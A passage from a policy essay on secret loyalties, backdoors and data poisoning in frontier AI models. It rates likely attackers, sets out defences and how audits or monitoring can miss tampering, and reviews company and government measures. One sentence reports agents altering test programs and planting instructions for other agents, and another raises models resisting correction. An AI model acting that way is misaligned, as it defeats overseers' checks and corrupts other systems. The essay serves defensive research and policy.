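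That candour is a reason to trust Anthropic's account of the problems it knows about. It is less useful for judging the risk of backdoors, because a company can't disclose one it hasn't found.

### Which attackers are likeliest

Banerjee and Aarne start with the attackers and ask who would be able and willing to tamper with a frontier model.

| Attacker | How likely an attack is | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
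| States | Most likely | Strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | They have access and know the gaps in monitoring, but risk prison |
| Terrorists | Moderately likely, with less chance of success than a state | They want to spread their cause or weaken an enemy's forces, but lack money and skill |
| Criminals | Not a leading concern | Theft and ransomware pay better |

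The threats from states and insiders overlap because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. If most insider attacks began that way, the ratings for states and insiders would largely measure the same danger.

Banerjee and Aarne pay particular attention to executives as insider threats, and cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a backdoor, because its software detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly until they were over. Junior engineers are a danger too, since they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than a chief executive who suddenly asks for access.

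The rating for terrorists looks too high for comparing catastrophes. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorists' attacks to be crude and easier to detect, and note that a foreign group would risk military retaliation that could destroy it. Terrorists who wanted to kill many people would probably do better to misuse an open model.

Banerjee and Aarne think a state is currently unlikely to bother sabotaging a rival's AI by making it less capable. They expect this to become plausible once AI is central to weapons, and point to Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's nuclear programme, as the sort of operation that might follow. They would be especially worried about attacks by states in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

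They also list misaligned AI as a possible attacker, though they thought current models probably lacked the intelligence and awareness to tamper with a successor's training. That judgement may still be right, but models have since attempted simpler kinds of tampering. In July 2026, agents altered test programs and tried to plant instructions for other companies' agents.

These ratings only compare attackers with one another, so states could be the most likely to attack a model's integrity even if such attacks were very rare. Much more would also have to happen for an attack to cause a catastrophe. Banerjee and Aarne based the ratings on their own reasoning about motives, skills and resources, without a survey or a count of attempts. They were arguing for the US government to spend money on a threat they consider neglected, which gives them some reason to stress it, but they play down several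 parts of it, including the threats from criminals and politically biased models.

### Comparisons with an AI takeover

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought consider AI-enabled coups about as important a problem as AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize power for themselves.

Many of the coups they describe would use AI that openly obeys a leader or that he keeps for himself, so this is not quite a comparison of compromise with accidental misalignment. To make that comparison, we would need to know how much of the danger from coups comes from secret loyalties. If it were a quarter, and coups and takeovers were equally important, secret loyalties would matter about a quarter as much as takeovers. Backdoors that don't lead to a coup, such as the one in the poisoned coding agent, would add to the risk from compromise.

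Forecasts of total AI risk don't show how much of it comes from each of the three routes. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but almost any mixture of the three could produce that total. They also note that few earlier surveys have systematically compared different AI risks, such as misuse and malfunction.

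None of the assessments above gives a probability that a covertly altered model will cause a catastrophe. Researchers could survey experts for an estimate. They could describe the three routes, ask experts to suppose that AI had contributed to a catastrophe by 2035, and have them divide 100 points among the possible causes. They would also need to explain how to classify cases involving a corrupt executive or an AI that tampers with its successor.

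Experts might not agree much even on a well-designed question, because a catastrophe caused by a backdoor has no precedent. In the Delphi study, the experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record on which to base estimates, including misalignment and concentration of power.

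## Which defences each threat calls for

Companies and governments have to choose defences without reliable estimates of how likely each of the three routes is. Some defences help whichever route is most likely, but several of the most familiar ones do little against a backdoor. In this table, "works" means a defence is among the best available against that route, though none of the nine is reliable on its own.

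| Defence | Misuse | Accidental misalignment | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening users and refusing harmful requests | Works | Does nothing | Helps partly |
| Alignment training | Helps partly | Works | Helps partly |
| Behavioural testing | Helps partly | Works | Helps partly |
| Access controls on weights, data and training systems | Helps partly | Helps partly | Works |
| Data provenance | Does nothing | Helps partly | Works |
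| Signed weights | Does nothing | Does nothing | Works against swapped models, does nothing against poisoned data |
| Insider safeguards, such as vetting staff and logging their work | Helps partly | Does nothing unless they also cover AI agents | Works |
| Monitoring in use | Works | Works | Helps partly |
| Several independent suppliers | Does nothing | Helps partly | Works if one attacker can't reach them all |

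User screening is the standard defence against misuse. A company can refuse to help a stranger design a weapon, and can close his account. But the customers of a poisoned coding agent are honest and their requests are innocent, so there is nobody to screen out. Refusals help a little against compromise, because an attacker may ask an AI for help with the tampering and be refused.

Signed weights make a swapped model easy to spot, because a valid signature shows that the model hasn't changed since the company approved it. Signing doesn't help against a model that became misaligned in training, which gets a valid signature like any other, and it doesn't stop a criminal from using a genuine model for help with hacking.

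Testing and alignment training work better against accidents than against backdoors, which can stay dormant in ordinary tests. In February 2026, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as quoted by NDTV.

Monitoring can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. It helps least when the action looks like an ordinary mistake, as the coding agent's flaws would look, and it can't cover people who run open models on their own computers.

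### Protecting a training run

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to slip poisoned examples into its post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe controls that could stop him at four points.

The company first makes its data hard to alter unnoticed. It computes a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It keeps the files on storage that nobody can overwrite, holds copies in separate places and recomputes the hashes from time to time. It also logs where each item came from and every filter or edit it went through. For AI-written text, it records which model was used, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. If the engineer edits an approved file, its hash no longer matches the one on record, and if he adds a new file, the company can see from the log who added it.

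Text from the web can be poisoned even when the log records its origin accurately, so the company still needs filters. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate these would have to be. They start from the 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, that planted a backdoor in small models, and assume that the same amount would work in a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. A filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned text would force the attacker to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still 0.00029% of the training data.

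The same filter would help more against an attack that needs more poison. The backdoor that ran commands needed about 100 million tokens to work even moderately well, and the filter would raise that to 100 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, which would be far harder to supply. But a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison would be hard to achieve, especially if it must not discard much good data.

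The second control is to require two people to approve any change to the data, the filters or the model in service. If one engineer in 100 would take a bribe, both engineers would do so in only about one random pair in 10,000. The risk is much higher if the engineer can choose his own reviewer. It could also rise as AI agents take over reviewing, because if both reviewers are copies of the same model, someone who had altered that model would control both approvals.

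Companies already use approvals to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic (2026) still publishes plans from October 2024 that require an employee who wants access to the weights to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval. The same controls would make it harder to overwrite the weights, though they would not bind a chief executive who could waive them.

Next, the company signs each saved copy of the model, along with a record of the data and settings that produced it. If someone later discovers a backdoor and its trigger, investigators can test the saved copies to find out when it appeared. If the backdoor stayed in the model from then on, each test would rule out half the remaining copies, so 1,000 copies would need only about ten tests.

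Between saves, the company has less protection. The weights change with every update, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Saving every version would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a copy after each of 100,000 updates would fill 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and compare the results. At present, two runs can differ by chance even if nobody has interfered with either, which makes it hard for an auditor to rule out tampering.

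Finally, the company checks that the model it audited is the one customers are using. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that a prototype in its live service checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also now signs all text passing between its internal systems, which has exposed one very rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the project is meant to address the risk that sophisticated attackers might one day modify the company's models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

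The check has to cover the system prompt too, since whoever altered Grok's instructions did so without changing its weights. It also has to be repeated after every update, because an audit applies only to the version tested. If one executive can approve a new fingerprint without an audit, he can get an altered model past the check. Giving an outside body a copy of the approved fingerprints would make that harder to hide.

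### Plans A, B and C

Davidson groups these protections into three plans, according to how much a company manages to put in place. To illustrate how much protection is lost when a step is missing, suppose (with invented figures) that recording and checking all the data stops 60% of attacks, and that audits of the finished model stop 70% of the rest.

| Plan | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Audits of the finished model | Protection against swaps | Attacks that get through |
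|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12% |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| C | No | Yes | No | Up to 100% |

Davidson suspects the leading companies are now in Plan C, where an attacker can replace the model after the audit, however good the audit was. He would devote only about 5% of additional machine-learning research to Plan C, because better machine learning can't fix a security problem. Anthropic's prototype is a step towards Plan B, though it may not cover every model in every setting.

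A company on Plan B can trust that it is serving the model it audited, but it doesn't know everything that went into that model. It therefore can't remove poisoned data before training, and its auditors lose their best source of clues. Davidson would look for other advantages to give the auditors, such as more computing power than the attacker has, or the freedom to retrain the model after the attacker has finished with it. He still expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually, and would use it only while a company prepares for Plan A. He would put about 55% of the research into Plan B, because companies are most likely to end up on it if superhuman AI arrives soon.

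The remaining 40% would go to Plan A, where an attacker has to get past both the data checks and the audit. The 12% in the table was calculated as if the two defences fail independently. This is optimistic, because data that looks harmless to a filter may also give an auditor little evidence. An insider who could practise against the filter would have an even better chance. Davidson suggests that, if experiments show that such practice helps a lot, companies should restrict who knows how their filters work.

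### Are secret loyalties easier to stop than accidents?

Banerjee argues that defending against secret loyalties is strictly easier than defending against accidental misalignment, and gives five reasons. These are most convincing when the attacker is a lone engineer at one company, and much less so when it is a state or the company's own chief executive.

If developers know how someone might plant a loyalty in a model, they can plant one themselves, study the traces it leaves and look for those traces in their real models. This is harder to do for accidents, because nobody knows in advance what form an accident will take. Banerjee admits that this is a weak claim, since knowing how an attack works doesn't guarantee a way to detect it. Researchers built the detector for edited neurons in roughly this way, though it may miss other kinds of tampering.

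Banerjee also expects attackers to have AIs do the technical research. They would then have to tell the AI what they want, and the company could look for those instructions. That should be easier than working out whether a superhuman AI is scheming. But this defence misses an outsider who poisons public text, or anyone who prepares the altered model on his own computers. It also fails if the people who read the logs answer to the attacker. And it depends on whose activity is monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's own document, notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees.

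His third reason is that a loyalty planted at one company probably won't exist at another, so a government can have different companies' models check each other's work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that it buy jointly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If each of three models had an independent 1% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, the chance that at least two of them did would be:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

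Accidental misalignment is more likely to affect several companies at once, because they all face the same unsolved problems. The incidents of July 2026 support this, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in similar ways. Banerjee allows for an exception if alignment is hard but possible, because one company may then solve it before the others and could use its models to check the other companies' models.

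Cross-checking fails if one attacker reaches every company. A single batch of poisoned web pages could end up in several companies' models, because developers collect much of the same public text. Banerjee thinks an attack on every company is unlikely, but he has in mind someone breaking into each of them. Cross-checking also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can judge its model's work. Banerjee thinks this will probably happen, so he doesn't consider cross-checking a complete answer. Even equally capable models might miss a slight slant in a compromised model's advice, because uncompromised models often give different advice too.

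The fourth reason is that a planted loyalty, once discovered, may have a culprit who can be removed. If investigators trace it to an engineer, the company can dismiss him and retrain the model with much more confidence that the loyalty won't return, and prosecutors can charge him. An accidentally misaligned model has no culprit, and the next training run may go wrong for the same reasons. However, if a foreign state is behind the loyalty, it can recruit another engineer, and if the chief executive is, he may control the investigation. The company must also deal with any later models that the compromised model helped to train. It may have to go back to a copy saved before the tampering, which is possible only if it kept one and can show that it is genuine.

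Finally, a secret loyalty has to serve somebody, and few people could arrange one. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of hostile and allied states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training systems would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors can test a model for loyalty to each of these people, but nobody can list all the ways a model might become misaligned by accident.

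The longer list would be harder to use because it would produce more false alarms. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a clean model, 25 tests would produce at least one about 22% of the time, and 2,000 tests would produce about 20. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, even untampered models gave some loyal-looking answers when auditors probed for a particular principal, so false alarms are a real problem. The list also doesn't help if it omits the real principal, or if the attack is a simple backdoor that involves no loyalty.

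Banerjee's comparison leaves out one advantage defenders have against accidents: no attacker has planned around their tests. This advantage would disappear if accidentally misaligned models became good at scheming.

### Defences that get in each other's way

Keeping a powerful model from the public limits misuse but makes insiders more powerful. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. The company also has a stronger internal system, Model 2, which Axios reports it does not plan to release. Zvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

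Zvi sees several plausible good reasons to hold Model 2 back, including the harm it might do. But holding it back gives some people inside one company a better research assistant than anyone outside has. An insider could use it to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and outsiders would have only weaker models to help them find it. Logging what insiders do with the model and letting independent evaluators use it would reduce this danger without releasing the model to everyone.

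Secrecy about audits involves a similar trade-off. If a company publishes its tests, an attacker can practise until his model passes them, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good and other researchers can't improve them. A company can publish how often its audits catch planted backdoors and show the tests only to outside evaluators.

Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its protections to attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees and the board. A malicious engineer could learn from it, but sharing it also makes it harder for an executive to weaken those protections unnoticed. Wide internal access is therefore probably right for a general plan, though not for the details of each test.

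Dividing up knowledge can also create risks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving separate teams different parts of the data filter, so that no ordinary insider understands all of it. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole filter, and that the teams may build a worse filter because they can't see each other's work.

Making models resist tampering could make accidents harder to fix. A developer might train a model to resist anyone who tries to give it a secret loyalty. But if the model's aims had already gone wrong, it might resist the developer's corrections as well. Banerjee raises the possibility of a model that resists only secret loyalties, but isn't sure it would work.

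Customers' privacy also limits what a company can investigate. Anthropic promises many customers that it will keep none of their data, and says that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. If nobody had kept a backdoored coding agent's output, its developer would also struggle to tell which customers had received flawed code. In May 2026, Anthropic said it had begun a major project to improve how it retains data for certain future models.

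### What AI companies have adopted

Besides the check on deployed weights, Anthropic's roadmap and its archive of earlier goals cover several defences against the three routes.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Route it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for ways past the filters on biological weapons | Completed | Misuse |
| Automated investigation of suspected attacks by users | Due 1 January 2027 | Misuse |
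| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | Due 1 January 2027 | Compromise and accidents |
| Stronger security for model weights and training | Due 1 July 2027 | Compromise and theft |
| Routine review of a sample of post-training data | Ended | Compromise and accidents |

Defences against misuse are the furthest along. Anthropic compared its automated search for weaknesses in its filters with a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Across 24 comparisons, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

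Anthropic ended its routine data review because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a recent repeat also found nothing. Ending it was a reasonable way to save effort if the aim was to catch widespread departures from the company's rules for Claude, but the results are weak evidence against poisoning. A representative sample will often miss a small batch of poisoned examples, and the review looked only for violations that Claude itself could recognise.

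Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The most dangerous attacks Davidson describes become possible at about that level of automation. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but its target date for stronger security is in July, so a delay of a few months could matter.

Protection against insiders is less settled. In May 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends much stronger protection across the industry once AI can automate research. Even the employees with the most access, including the chief executive,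 should then be unable to use a company's models to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation explicitly covers unauthorised changes to the models.

Anthropic says it can't commit to such recommendations unless other developers follow them too. It reasons that if careful companies slow down alone, the least careful will set the pace of development. This is a better argument against pausing development than against restraining executives. A company can limit its own chief executive's power whatever its rivals do, although the extra checks would take some time.

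GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. It worries that some may use Anthropic's retreat from firm commitments as an excuse to weaken their own. Still, it thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't honour.

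### What governments have done and what is still a proposal

The US government has supported some of the necessary research. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has run TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for investment in systems for controlling AI, and for a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Banerjee and Aarne object that the planned centre would serve industries that use AI, such as power and banking, and leave out the companies that build it. They want developers to join, with legal protection so that sharing details of a poisoning attempt doesn't count as collusion between competitors.

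They also want the government to hire experts to attack AI companies' defences. They cite Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. It exposed serious weaknesses and led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. An AI version would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Intelligence specialists would try to break in, while machine-learning experts would try to corrupt the training system. The machine-learning experts would work on a test copy, because an attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars.

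Another of their proposals is a voluntary federal security standard with three levels of protection:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states, on their highest-priority operations | About 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion |

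The top level needs technology that doesn't exist yet, so Banerjee and Aarne also propose new government research programmes on detecting altered models, securing training and working safely with AI that nobody fully trusts. The standard would be voluntary, but federal agencies could use it when deciding which AI to buy, which would give companies a commercial reason to do work that customers can't see.

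Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most federal rules on insider threats refer to people, even though AI agents now have access to sensitive military data. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and withdrawing its access if it misbehaves. They were writing about accidental misalignment, but a government department could apply the same measures to a model that someone had altered, and could cut off its access without first knowing which problem it had.

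Anthropic is due to publish two more policy proposals, one on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies (15 December 2026) and one on controlling the pace of AI development (15 January 2027). The first could help protect against compromise if the evaluators can see training records as well as finished models. Anthropic's existing proposal for a legal framework lists biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research as the priority risks. It has no separate category for covert tampering, so a developer could comply with a similar law by describing misuse and accidents in detail and backdoors only briefly.
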